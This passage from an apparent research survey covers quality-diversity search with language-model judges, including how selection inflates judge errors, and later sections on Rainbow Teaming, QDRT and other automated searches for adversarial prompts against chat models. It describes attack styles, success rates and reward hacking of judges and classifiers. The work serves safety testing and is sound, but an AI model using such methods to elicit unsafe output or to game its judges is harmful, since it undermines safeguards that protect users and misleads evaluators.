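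Whether an archive appears to be becoming more varied can also depend on how distance is measured. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which searches for varied recommendations, a language model judges whether each new entry is novel by comparing it with its nearest neighbors. The archive kept growing, but the average distance between embeddings hardly changed after about 100 evaluations. According to the paper, the later entries were probably distinct ideas within a region the archive already spanned, so they added variety that average distance would not capture.

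Overlap of wording is a cruder measure of variety, because bad writing can easily produce unusual wording. Bradley and colleagues tried a search that accepted a text as a future example only if its wording was different enough from all earlier ones. It covered more cells than several other baselines but had low QD scores. Those scores improved a good deal when the search also rejected texts with low quality scores.

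### Why searching makes the judge's errors worse

Even if a judge's scores are right on average for texts picked at random, they will tend to be too high for elites. An elite is the highest-scoring text its cell has received, and texts that the judge greatly overrates are more likely to become elites.

Suppose every text in a cell has a true quality of 0.5, and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

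| Texts judged in the cell | Expected score of the elite | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

A run of 2,000 texts spread evenly over 20 cells would put 100 in each. The archive's measured QD score would be about 15, although its true score would be 10. Judging only one text per cell would give the correct total on average.

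Real texts also differ in true quality, so selection does some good. If true quality varies around 0.5 with the same standard deviation as the errors, the best of 100 texts will have an expected score of 0.85 and a true quality of 0.68. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general relation. In the simplest case, the share of the winner's measured lead that is real is

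$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality} + \text{variance of error}},$$

which is one half in this example. The share falls as a cell fills up with texts that are about equally good, because the remaining differences in score are then mostly error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that when a system picks the best of $K$ candidates, the expected overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, apart from any constant offset, where $v$ limits the spread of the errors. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises this limit by only about 41%. The result extends to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centered on zero and their spread stays within the same limit, whatever the search has found so far.

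QDAIF may well violate that condition, because its elites become examples for new texts. If the judge overrates a certain turn of phrase, the writer will copy it into later candidates, and the judge will overrate those too. The table above would then understate the problem.

In the human study of QDAIF, human ratings generally rose with the judge's scores, but the relation disappeared for scores between 0.995 and 1. MAP-Elites replaces an elite for any improvement in score, however small, so the search keeps selecting for differences in that range even though they no longer track human ratings. One opinion that scored 0.99 consisted of three nearly identical sentences saying that vegetables provide vitamin K but taste bland.

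A judge can also look more reliable in ordinary tests than it is at choosing elites. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used a judge to pick the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, and among responses to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Texts competing for a cell have the same topic and similar traits, so the lower correlation is probably the better guide to how well a judge chooses between them.

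Errors in the descriptor cause a different problem, because a misclassified text can fill an empty cell without outscoring another text. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) measured this effect using simulated robots, with exact quality scores but noisy trait measurements. The archive held 2,937 solutions when each candidate was evaluated once and 1,957 when each was evaluated five times, so high coverage can partly reflect misclassification.

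### Repeated scores and panels of judges

In robotics, the usual remedy is to evaluate each candidate several times before storing it, as *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) explains. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) avoids the repeated evaluations by keeping several solutions in each cell, so that one lucky result counts for less. Both methods correct for lucky scores, but a language model that overrates a text will usually overrate it again. GPT-4's ratings of a poem hardly changed when repeated, so averaging them would remove little of the error.

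Giving the judge worked examples had mixed results in QDAIF. With eight examples for judging genre, the average human rating of the stories rose from 3.43 to 4.03, but agreement between the judge and readers about genre fell from 80% to 57%. These figures come from small samples.

A panel of different models can cancel errors that its members don't share. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

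$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine language models on a labelling task, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data and obtained about 2.6 effective votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family adds more than a new prompt. The panel still did better than any single member.

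In the example with 100 texts per cell, one judge overstated the elite's quality by 0.25. Nine independent judges would reduce that to 0.08, but nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 would reduce it only to 0.17, and an unlimited number of them would still leave 0.16.

Afrin and Shihab found that using five judges instead of one modestly improved selection on school-level math problems, where the right answers are known. With 32 candidates to choose from, the share of correct selections rose by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the candidates was very small and solved only 3% of the problems, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

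They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a florid style by 0.2, the scores are the same as if florid texts were 0.2 better, so agreement among the judges doesn't show that they are right. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a related effect when judges supply the reward in reinforcement learning. If the judges share a doubt, the trained model refuses, and using a jury of judges does not prevent this.

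### Comparisons and checks

MAP-Elites only needs to know whether a new text is better than the elite, so a judge can compare the two directly instead of scoring each one. Rainbow Teaming, a QD search for adversarial prompts, uses direct comparison. In Landesberg's test with two responses per prompt, direct comparison raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. One reason is that coarse scores often tie, as they did in 67% of comparisons in the larger test. With direct comparison, the judge also reassesses the elite against each new competing text, whereas a stored score of 0.95 that was too high by chance can keep out better texts for the rest of the run.

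But an elite faces many comparisons, and a single wrong verdict removes it. If a judge has an independent 10% chance of preferring the worse text in each comparison, an elite has a 12% chance of surviving 20 weaker challengers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate when picking a verified solution from a group containing four to seven flawed ones than when comparing it with one flawed solution. Some of that drop is inevitable, since the verified solution has to beat every rival. Comparisons also don't produce the absolute quality values that are added up in a QD score. And a judge biased toward florid prose will favor it in comparisons as well as in scores.

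Checks that don't depend on a judge's opinion are harder to fool. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes production systems that optimized prompts against a judge, producing some prompts that imitated the judge's phrasing and others that exploited correct labels leaked from the environment. Fixed rules in ordinary software brought both problems under control. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) tested a judge that chose among four answers to each of 30 questions. Choosing freely, the judge got 3 right, while a majority vote got 6. When the judge could overrule the default only if its choice passed a fixed evidence check, the total rose to 8. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence that the check helped.

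Simple checks could reject stories that repeat a sentence or never mention the politician, which would have caught some of QDAIF's failures. But they couldn't measure how interesting the relationship between the spy and the politician is. Even for questions with a right answer, a judge without access to that answer is easy to mislead. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that optimizing answers against such judges made the answers more persuasive but not more accurate, and that prompting the judge to work out the answer again did not solve the problem.

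### Scoring the archive with a different judge

A new judge can score the finished archive without having influenced which texts are in it. In the earlier example, the elites had a score of 0.75 but a true quality of 0.5. If a second judge's errors have the same spread as the first judge's and a correlation of 0.34 with them, it will give those elites about 0.59 on average. This is much closer to their true quality, but still too high because the two judges share some errors. Researchers also have to keep the second judge's scores out of later decisions. If they use those scores to choose between several archives, they select for the second judge's errors too.

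The choice of second judge can matter a great deal for open-ended text. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that one judge ranked higher tended to rank lower with the other. A better score from one held-out judge is therefore weak evidence that a search has produced better stories, unless people have also rated a sample of them.

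## How new candidates are made, and whether reusing old ones helps

A judge can only choose among the candidates that a search produces, so the archive also depends on how the search makes new ones. In robotics, mutation often means making small random changes to a list of numbers, and many of the altered lists still describe a working robot. But random changes to the letters of a story produce misspellings, and random changes to a program usually stop it from running.

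### Learning to edit from programmers

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) replaced random changes with edits from a language model. The model was trained on changes programmers had made, each saved with a short message describing it. Given a program and a message such as "fix the loop", it can produce an edited program, so the user can steer the mutation in plain language.

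One test measured how often a single mutation repaired every bug in a program. When the program had five bugs, none of 100,000 random mutations succeeded. If a random mutation had a 1 in 100 chance of repairing each bug, it would repair all five about once in ten billion attempts. A model that has learned from bug fixes can correct several bugs in one edit.

In the main experiment, MAP-Elites used this kind of mutation to write Python programs that build simulated walking robots. The axes were the robot's height, width and mass, each divided into 12 intervals, giving 1,728 cells. Each run evaluated 1,024,000 programs, or about 590 per cell. QDAIF's two-axis story grid received at most 50 texts per cell, so a search over stories can tolerate far fewer failed attempts.

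Fine-tuning the editing model on changes that had succeeded in earlier runs raised the QD score. A simpler version, described in an appendix to *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, didn't help. It paused a run to fine-tune the story-writing model on up to ten of the best stories from each cell. Fine-tuning the whole model once lowered the QD score by about 3 points on average, and the best setting with repeated fine-tuning scored 78.74, compared with 84.09 without fine-tuning. Bradley and colleagues suspect overfitting. A model trained on the archive may get better at producing texts like those already there, rather than the different or better ones the search needs.

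### Continuing a series of archived texts

A language model can also produce variations without special training. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, put several parents in a prompt, one after another, and let the model continue the series. The algorithm splits the continuation into new candidates and discards any that are invalid. In symbols, a new candidate is a draw

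$$x' \sim p_{\text{LM}}(\,\cdot \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_k),$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ are the parents. QDAIF's opinions and stories came from this method.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that several parents should work better than one, and one better than none, because the model can better infer what good solutions have in common when it sees more examples. They ran basic tests on strings of six binary digits. As the number of parents rose, the share of valid strings approached 100%. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, because with five the model more often copied a parent exactly. The children also resembled their parents. When all the parents were within one digit of 111111, the children were closer to that string than to 000000.

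For strings like these, a language model uses a lot of compute to do something simple. In a test where the goal was a string of ten ones, 16 of 20 runs with the language model reached it, compared with all 20 using ordinary crossover and random flips. The method is more useful when a good candidate has to look like something a person would write. On the task of finding a compact formula to fit a dataset, a model trained on scientific papers did at least as well as gplearn, a popular tool built for the purpose. A general-purpose model of similar size did worse. Giving gplearn the same starting formulas didn't improve its results, so the scientific model probably succeeded partly because of the formulas it had seen in training.

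Copying what the parents have in common also copies their flaws. When QDAIF started without hand-written seed texts, all five opinions that readers rated contained stray lines from the prompt, such as "Here is a random opinion piece". A slower variant drew its examples from a larger pool and changed only one of them at each iteration. Its opinions lacked the stray lines, and readers rated them 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the standard method. But the variant got lower ratings for story endings, and with hand-written seeds the two methods were nearly tied overall.

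### Undirected and directed mutation

Continuing a series is undirected mutation, because the search doesn't specify what kind of text to write and the judge assigns the result to a cell afterwards. QDAIF's instruction to rewrite a poem in "a different" genre and tone is also undirected, because it doesn't name the new ones. Directed mutation picks a target cell first and names it in the instruction.

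Undirected mutation can find kinds of text that nobody thought to ask for, but it tends to miss kinds that the model seldom writes. QDAIF's poetry search left limerick cells empty for this reason. Suppose that 1% of undirected rewrites are limericks, spread evenly over the five tones. Each limerick cell has a 0.2% chance of receiving any given poem, and a 67% chance of still being empty after 200 poems. If the search instead picks a random target cell each time, and the model always writes the requested kind of poem, each of the 25 cells gets eight poems on average and has only a 0.03% chance of still being empty.

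*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole search on directed mutation. Each iteration picks a random parent from the archive and a different cell as the target. A language model then rewrites the parent once for each axis, for example first to change a question's topic and then its length. The search discards any result whose wording is too close to the parent's.

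Choosing the target first also lets the search concentrate on cells whose current elites are weak. It removes the need for a classifier, since the search stores each new text under its target, but this saves only one call per text. With $K$ axes, QDAIF makes $K + 1$ calls, one to write the text and $K$ to classify it, while Rainbow Teaming makes $K$ calls, all to write the text.

Skipping the classifier is risky if the model doesn't follow the instruction. When Bradley and colleagues named the target in QDAIF, GPT-4 sometimes answered a request for a limerick with a long poem of several five-line verses, which it then classified as a hymn. QDAIF stored the poem under that label and left the limerick cell open for another attempt. A search without a classifier would have stored the poem as a limerick and overstated its own coverage.

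Directed mutation also requires a description of every cell. Each cell in a grid of genres and tones has one, but a writer can't work out what to write from the unnamed coordinates that UMAP derives from embeddings. And a search that concentrates on weak cells may make many attempts at combinations that no text can satisfy, which an undirected search wouldn't aim for.

### Two tests of reuse

Both kinds of mutation can start from archived texts, but directed mutation can also work without them. A program can go through the cells one by one, prompt the model for a text of each kind, and keep the best. Archived texts are useful as stepping stones only if starting from them gives better results than this loop. Two experiments come close to testing this, but their results conflict.

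The first is a search for trivia questions that a small model, Llama 2-chat 7B, answers wrongly. A judge compares its answers with those of the 70-billion-parameter version, which is treated as more reliable. The archive's three axes are the topic, the question word (such as "who" or "when") and the question's length. Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full search with a version that wrote every question from scratch.

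| Method | Mean quality | Coverage | Overlap in wording (self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing archived questions | 0.91 | 97% | 0.50 |
| Writing from scratch | 0.79 | 90% | 0.60 |

Reuse did better on all three measures, with reported uncertainties of 0.01 or 0.02 each. The questions it produced also shared less wording, although they descended from one another. Most of the cells that writing from scratch left empty were for short questions. This may be because the search could shorten a question, store it, and later shorten it again, while a model that starts from scratch each time writes questions of its usual length.

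The comparison shows that having a parent helps, but not that the parent has to come from another cell. Testing that would require a third version that improves each question only within its own cell. The safety experiments with Rainbow Teaming included such a version, and it also did worse than the full search.

In QDAIF's poetry experiment, by contrast, GPT-4 did about as well writing poems from scratch as rewriting archived ones when the instruction named a random genre and tone. Both methods easily filled the 25 cells in three runs each. Naming the target seems to have removed most of the benefit that reuse brought to the undirected search, probably because the random genre and tone vary the instruction directly, without needing a different parent poem.

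An earlier version of GPT-4, from April 2023, gave a result more favorable to reuse. Rewriting archived poems left three cells empty, and direct requests left more. So direct requests may be enough with one version of a model but not with another.

Neither poetry score measures how closely related the poems are. Every poem in the directed search descends from the same seed haiku, and in one line of descent GPT-3.5-Turbo began poem after poem with "In fields of emerald, a gentle sway". These poems count as different kinds because the grid measures only genre and tone. Bradley and colleagues present the resemblance as a benefit of rewriting, and it is useful to a writer who wants variations on a draft, but someone who wants 25 unrelated poems has a reason to prefer direct requests.

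### When a loop over the cells is enough

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the poetry instruction contains nearly everything the generating model needs, while the trivia instruction leaves out the target model's weaknesses. GPT-4 can write a dark limerick without seeing an example. But a request for a short history question that Llama 2-chat 7B will get wrong doesn't specify which questions those are. If Llama 2-chat 7B answered an archived question incorrectly, that is evidence of a weakness, and the model may get related questions wrong too.

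This is an inference from two experiments that also differ in other ways. The poems came from a stronger model and had only 25 cells to fill. GPT-4's whole-number ratings could also hide a small improvement. An experiment that varied only the difficulty of hitting a cell would give better evidence.

A simple calculation shows why that difficulty matters. If a direct request produces an acceptable text for a cell with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

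$$1 - (1 - s)^n.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $s = 0.5$, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 99.6% of the time. A parent could hardly improve on that, and a loop is simpler to run. With $s = 0.01$, eight attempts produce a success only 8% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 300 attempts. If a parent from another cell raised $s$ to 0.1, 29 attempts would be enough to reach 95%. The search would first have to find that parent, but one useful parent may help fill many cells.

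A plain loop is therefore a sensible first step when the cells have names and a good text doesn't depend on facts that only testing can reveal. If some cells stay empty or weak after several attempts, texts from the other cells become worth trying as parents. Published comparisons should also include the loop, because undirected QDAIF's lead over plain requests for poems could not show whether evolution was necessary.

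### Different models in one search

If cells stay empty because of one model's tendencies, a different model might fill them. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tested this on Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A warrior's quality depends on how long it survives compared with its opponents. One axis of the archive combines the warrior's code length and lifespan, and the other is the share of memory it touches. The simulator measures all of this, so a language-model judge's errors can't affect the results.

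DEI runs four searches side by side, each with its own archive and model: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In 90% of calls the model mutates an archived warrior, and in the rest it writes a new one. After each round, every search sends its best warrior to the other three, which add it to their opponents and, if the cell it belongs in is empty, to their archives. At the end, DEI merges the four archives, keeping the best warrior for each cell.

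Donaghy and Rastogi emphasize the comparison between DEI's four searches, which together made 248 calls per round, and a single search by one model, which made 250. The four searches' merged archive had a 124% higher QD score than the single search. DEI differs from the single search in two ways, because it splits the search into four and mixes the models. A third condition, in which all four searches used the same model, separates the effects of these changes.

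| Condition | Coverage | QD score |
|---|---|---|
| One search, one model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Splitting the search raised the QD score by 9.39 and lowered coverage by 4 percentage points. Mixing the models added another 16.05 to the QD score and raised coverage by 21.6 points. By these figures, mixing accounts for about 63% of the total gain in QD score and all of the gain in coverage.

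The QD scores are less reliable than the coverage figures because they are reported inconsistently in the paper. According to the graph's caption, the same-model searches had the highest QD score through the final round, but in the table the mixed models have a clear lead. The mix had the best coverage in both. The QD score also depends on the opponents, and it is unclear from the definition whether they were the same in all three conditions.

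The table has a single row for the same-model searches, so it doesn't show how the best of the four models did when it ran all four searches. If one model is much better at Core War than the others, a mix that includes it could beat the same-model average even if the models don't complement one another. A separate test against warriors written by people doesn't rule this out. The best warrior from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, beat or tied with 85% of the human-written warriors in the mixed condition and 82.5% in the same-model condition, but the standard deviations were around 10 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The weaker models gained more, but they were also receiving warriors from a stronger model.

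The exchanged warriors are better evidence that the models complement one another, because different models often supplied kinds of warrior that a search was missing. In the mixed condition, 42% to 48% of the warriors that a search received belonged in cells it hadn't filled. When every search used the same model, the share was 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 9% and 14% for the other three. But there was no condition in which four different models worked without exchanging warriors, so it is unclear how much of the added coverage came from reusing another model's warriors and how much would have appeared just from merging four separate archives.

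## Archives of adversarial prompts

In red teaming, testers search for adversarial prompts, which are inputs that make a model misbehave, so that developers can fix the weaknesses before someone exploits them. For example, an adversarial prompt might get a model to help with a fraud it would normally refuse to discuss. As with the trivia questions, only testing can reveal which prompts will work. Variety matters because a model that has learned to refuse one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another.

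### How Rainbow Teaming searches

In the safety version of Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. The risk category is the kind of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, and the attack style is how the prompt disguises or justifies the request, such as slang or role play. Both traits describe the prompt, but its quality depends on how unsafe the target model's response is.

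A language model first writes prompts from scratch for each risk category and rewrites them in different styles. In the next step, directed mutation, a second language model (the mutator) adapts a randomly chosen parent prompt to fit a different target cell, and a filter discards the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.

The search sends each remaining prompt to the target model, and a judge compares the response with the one elicited by the target cell's elite. If the new response is less safe, the new prompt replaces the elite.

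The mutator and the judge were both versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The judge gave four verdicts, two for each order of the responses, because language models tend to favor an answer based on its position. These verdicts took four of the seven model calls in each iteration.

The choice of target cell favors weak ones. Let $F_c$ be the probability that the response to the elite of cell $c$ is unsafe, according to Llama Guard, a classifier that Meta built to detect harmful text. The search picks cell $c$ with probability

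$$P(c) \propto e^{-F_c/t}, \qquad t = 0.1.$$

The published pseudocode omits the minus sign, but the paper's text describes a preference for low values. Suppose 99 cells have $F_c = 0.95$ and one has $F_c = 0.5$. That cell then has about 90 times the weight of any other, so the search picks it 48% of the time, compared with 1% under uniform sampling. If no prompt could succeed there, nearly half of the search effort would be wasted.

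Llama Guard's score affects only where the method searches, while the judge's comparisons determine which prompts it stores. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried using the score for both. The resulting archive did better by Llama Guard's count but worse by GPT-4's, a sign of reward hacking. Many scores also soon reached the maximum of 1, after which the search rarely replaced an elite. This test replaced both the judging model and the comparisons, so it can't separate their effects.

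### What the success rate counts

After 2,000 iterations, each run had an archive of 100 prompts. The attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, was about 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four are small models from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Samvelyan (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, that the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

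The share of responses counted as unsafe depends on the judge. Four of the paper's authors labeled 100 responses and found 70% of them unsafe on average, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. GPT-4 was about as reliable as another human labeler, since it agreed with a person on 81% of responses and two people agreed with each other on 83%.

Using automated evaluation to select prompts can inflate the success rate it measures. In a cybersecurity version of the search, the same kind of automated evaluation guided the search and measured its success. It rated every prompt in the archives as successful for all four target models. Human experts put the figure between 80% and 94%, depending on the model.

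A success rate of 92% also doesn't measure an attacker's chance of getting a particular harmful response, because the search may use any request that fits a risk category and can settle on those the target model answers most readily. Samvelyan and colleagues tried Rainbow Teaming on 100 specific harmful behaviors from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Of 1,000 prompts, Llama Guard classified 66 as successful and the benchmark's own classifier only 8, even though one harmful response in four attempts was enough. Rainbow Teaming still did better than PAIR, an earlier method that refines attacks on one behavior at a time. With the same mutator, and with Llama Guard as the classifier, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 behaviors and PAIR on 11.

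### Full cells with similar prompts

Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter uses BLEU, a measure of how many short sequences of words two texts share. It rejects rewrites that score 0.6 or more against their parent prompt, which is about 24% of all rewrites. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search against Llama 2-chat 7B with and without this filter.

| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
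| Attack success rate (GPT-4) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU (overlap among the prompts) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Without the filter, nearly every attack succeeded, but the prompts shared much more of their wording. A standard compression program, which shrinks repetitive text more, reduced the unfiltered archive to about 16% of its size and the filtered one to about 32%.

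This repetition is possible because the categories overlap. One prompt can be about both fraud and hacking, so a small change may be enough for the search to store an effective attack under another category. Many versions of one attack reveal fewer weaknesses than the same number of different attacks. A tester who looked only at coverage and success would still prefer the unfiltered archive, and it could help find a single weakness that attacks can exploit across many categories.

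The filter compares each rewrite only with its parent. Two rewrites of the same parent can both differ from it and still be nearly identical to each other, so the filter reduces repetition in the archive but does not eliminate it.

A cell's label can also be wrong, since no classifier checks it. The attack success rate measured with Llama Guard partly checks the labels afterwards, because an attack counts only if the response falls into the assigned risk category. The rate for Llama 2-chat 7B was 95%, which suggests that most of the risk labels were right. There was no comparable check on attack style.

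*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses judge models to assign prompts to cells in a grid of 14 risk categories by 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. By the judges' assignments, Rainbow Teaming covered 40%, 66% and 46% of the grid in searches against three target models. For comparison, placing 154 prompts in the grid at random would fill about 63% of the cells, because some would receive several prompts and others none.

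These figures don't apply directly to the original archives, because Wang and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming themselves, with different categories and a weak set of starting prompts. Their judge also had to pick a single style for each prompt, although a prompt can combine styles such as role play and slang. Still, the figures show how much measured coverage can depend on whether it counts the cells the search aimed for or those a judge assigns afterwards.

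### Teaching a model to refuse archived attacks

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the archives as training data. Their 15 searches against Llama 2-chat 7B produced 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total, and they set aside three archives for testing. They used a larger version of Llama 2 to write safe refusals to the 1,200 prompts in the other 12, then fine-tuned the 7B model on the pairs of prompts and refusals.

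| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the held-out archives (GPT-4) | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of the held-out archives (Llama Guard) | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of a fresh search (GPT-4) | 92% | 39% |
| Success of PAIR on JailbreakBench (Llama Guard) | 14% | 0% |
| School-level math (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score | 0.883 | 0.897 |
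| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The fine-tuned model gave an unsafe response to about one of the 300 held-out prompts. But when Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming again, with the fine-tuned model as the target, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

The fresh search is a harder test than the held-out prompts. The held-out and training prompts came from searches that used the same mutator, grid and original model. The held-out prompts therefore probably resembled the training data, and none of them exploited weaknesses specific to the fine-tuned model. A fresh search can find such weaknesses because it uses the fine-tuned model's responses to decide which prompts to keep and develop.

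A search also makes many attempts and keeps the ones that work. If a model gave an unsafe response to just 0.3% of attempts, and the search made 300 independent attempts at each cell, the share of cells with at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{300} \approx 59\%.$$

The real search probably made a similar number of attempts per cell, but they weren't independent, and many were weaker than the finished attacks in the held-out archives, so the calculation doesn't predict the 39%. It does show that a tiny failure rate on a fixed set of prompts is compatible with successful attacks in many cells, even if the search learns nothing new. Real attackers can also keep trying, so the fresh search is more informative about safety in use than the fixed set.

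Capability scores fell slightly, by 0.5 percentage points on the math test and 0.7 on the knowledge test. The helpfulness score, which comes from a model trained to predict human preferences, fell by 0.005. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute that drop to training only on adversarial prompts and suggest mixing in ordinary requests, but they didn't test this.

None of these measures covers harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request in slang for a scene about a bank robbery. Every training example paired an attack with a refusal, so the model could have learned to refuse anything that looks like an attack. Llama 2's original system prompt, which stressed safety, reduced the success rate of Rainbow Teaming from 92% to 51%, but Meta withdrew it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

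The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of variety. That would require fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same number of less varied attacks, such as those in an unfiltered archive. The archive's prompts were varied, but the training responses were all refusals. Fine-tuning on them could therefore help the model refuse a wider range of attacks, but it wouldn't train the model to write more varied responses.

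Samvelyan and colleagues report only one round of searching and fine-tuning, but they expect further rounds to make the model even safer. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) observes that Rainbow Teaming and its successors optimize only the attacks, and that few methods search for attacks and defenses together.

### Training models to write the attacks

Wang and colleagues went on to train models to write the attacks. Their method, QDRT, uses four attackers based on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each training step names a cell, and an attacker has to write a prompt for it. For a prompt $x$, risk category $c$ and attack style $s$, the reward is

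$$r(c, s, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[\,p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x)\; u(x, y)\,\bigr],$$

where $y$ is the target model's response and $u$ is the probability that it is unsafe. The other two factors are the probabilities, according to the judges, that the attack has the requested category and style. If these probabilities are 0.8 for the category, 0.5 for the style and 0.9 for an unsafe response, the reward is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. An attack that works but belongs in another cell therefore earns little.

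Every 400 training steps, the attackers divide the 11 styles among themselves by taking turns claiming the ones they produce most often. An archive with several prompts per cell stores earlier attacks, and training draws on these about half the time.

The table compares coverage and QD score, out of a possible 154, for four of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
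|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32.1 | 66%, 53.2 | 46%, 60.0 |
| Fine-tuning with the cell named | 75%, 64.0 | 83%, 66.3 | 82%, 101.1 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

The comparison with Rainbow Teaming isn't quite fair, because the trained attackers learned from examples that PAIR had already improved, while Rainbow Teaming started from the raw ones. GFlowNets, a reinforcement learning method, is a better baseline because QDRT uses it as its learning algorithm. The baseline trains a single attacker to write prompts with probabilities proportional to their reward, without specifying a target cell, so the difference between the two comes from QDRT's target cells, specialized attackers and archive.

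Naming the cell probably accounts for a good part of QDRT's lead in coverage. An attacker that was given the cell's name and fine-tuned on examples, without reinforcement learning, covered as many cells as GFlowNets or slightly more. The number of attackers mattered less. Against Gemma-2-9B, two attackers covered 96% of the grid and eight covered 98%, while the QD score rose from 91.3 to 99.6. Wang and colleagues don't report results for a single attacker with named cells, which would separate the two effects more clearly.

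GPT-4.1 judged the attack styles during both training and evaluation, so the attackers could have learned its quirks. Wang and colleagues therefore relabeled the styles with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. QDRT's scores fell to 96.2, 91.9 and 117.4, but it still beat GFlowNets, which scored 71.7, 73.7 and 91.8. This supports the claim that the attacks differ in style, but it doesn't show that the responses were as harmful as the scores imply, because the harm ratings still came from Llama Guard 3, the classifier that had supplied part of the reward.

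Unlike Rainbow Teaming's archives, the archives in this evaluation contain prompts written by trained models, so high coverage is evidence of what those models can write. But the variety depends on the requests, since each attacker is given a cell to aim for. The result shows that a few small models can learn to carry out many different instructions, not that they would give varied answers to the same instruction.

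### Using archives to compare models

An archive also records a model's weaknesses, and developers might want to compare those of several models. A fair comparison requires a separate search for each model. Running one archive against all of them would take the least compute, but the results can be misleading. When Samvelyan and colleagues tried the prompts they had found for Mistral 7B on Llama 2-chat 7B, 1% succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard. Prompts from searches against Llama 2-chat 7B itself succeeded 95% of the time. The Mistral archive had missed nearly all of Llama 2's weaknesses because Mistral was easier to attack, so the search could succeed without finding stronger prompts.

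Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, ran such searches against GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training. The three commercial models, the study's main targets, date from 2024 and early 2025. The study's grid has 216 cells, which combine six attack strategies, six text encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The searches filled 36 of them.

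Coverage was only 16.7%, but many of the empty cells may be impossible to fill. The search assembles prompts from templates, so a prompt's strategy and encoding largely determine its length. Coverage stopped rising after about 20 of 30 generations, which fits this explanation. Counting only the cells that a solution could fill, as Mouret and Clune do, would probably give a much higher figure.

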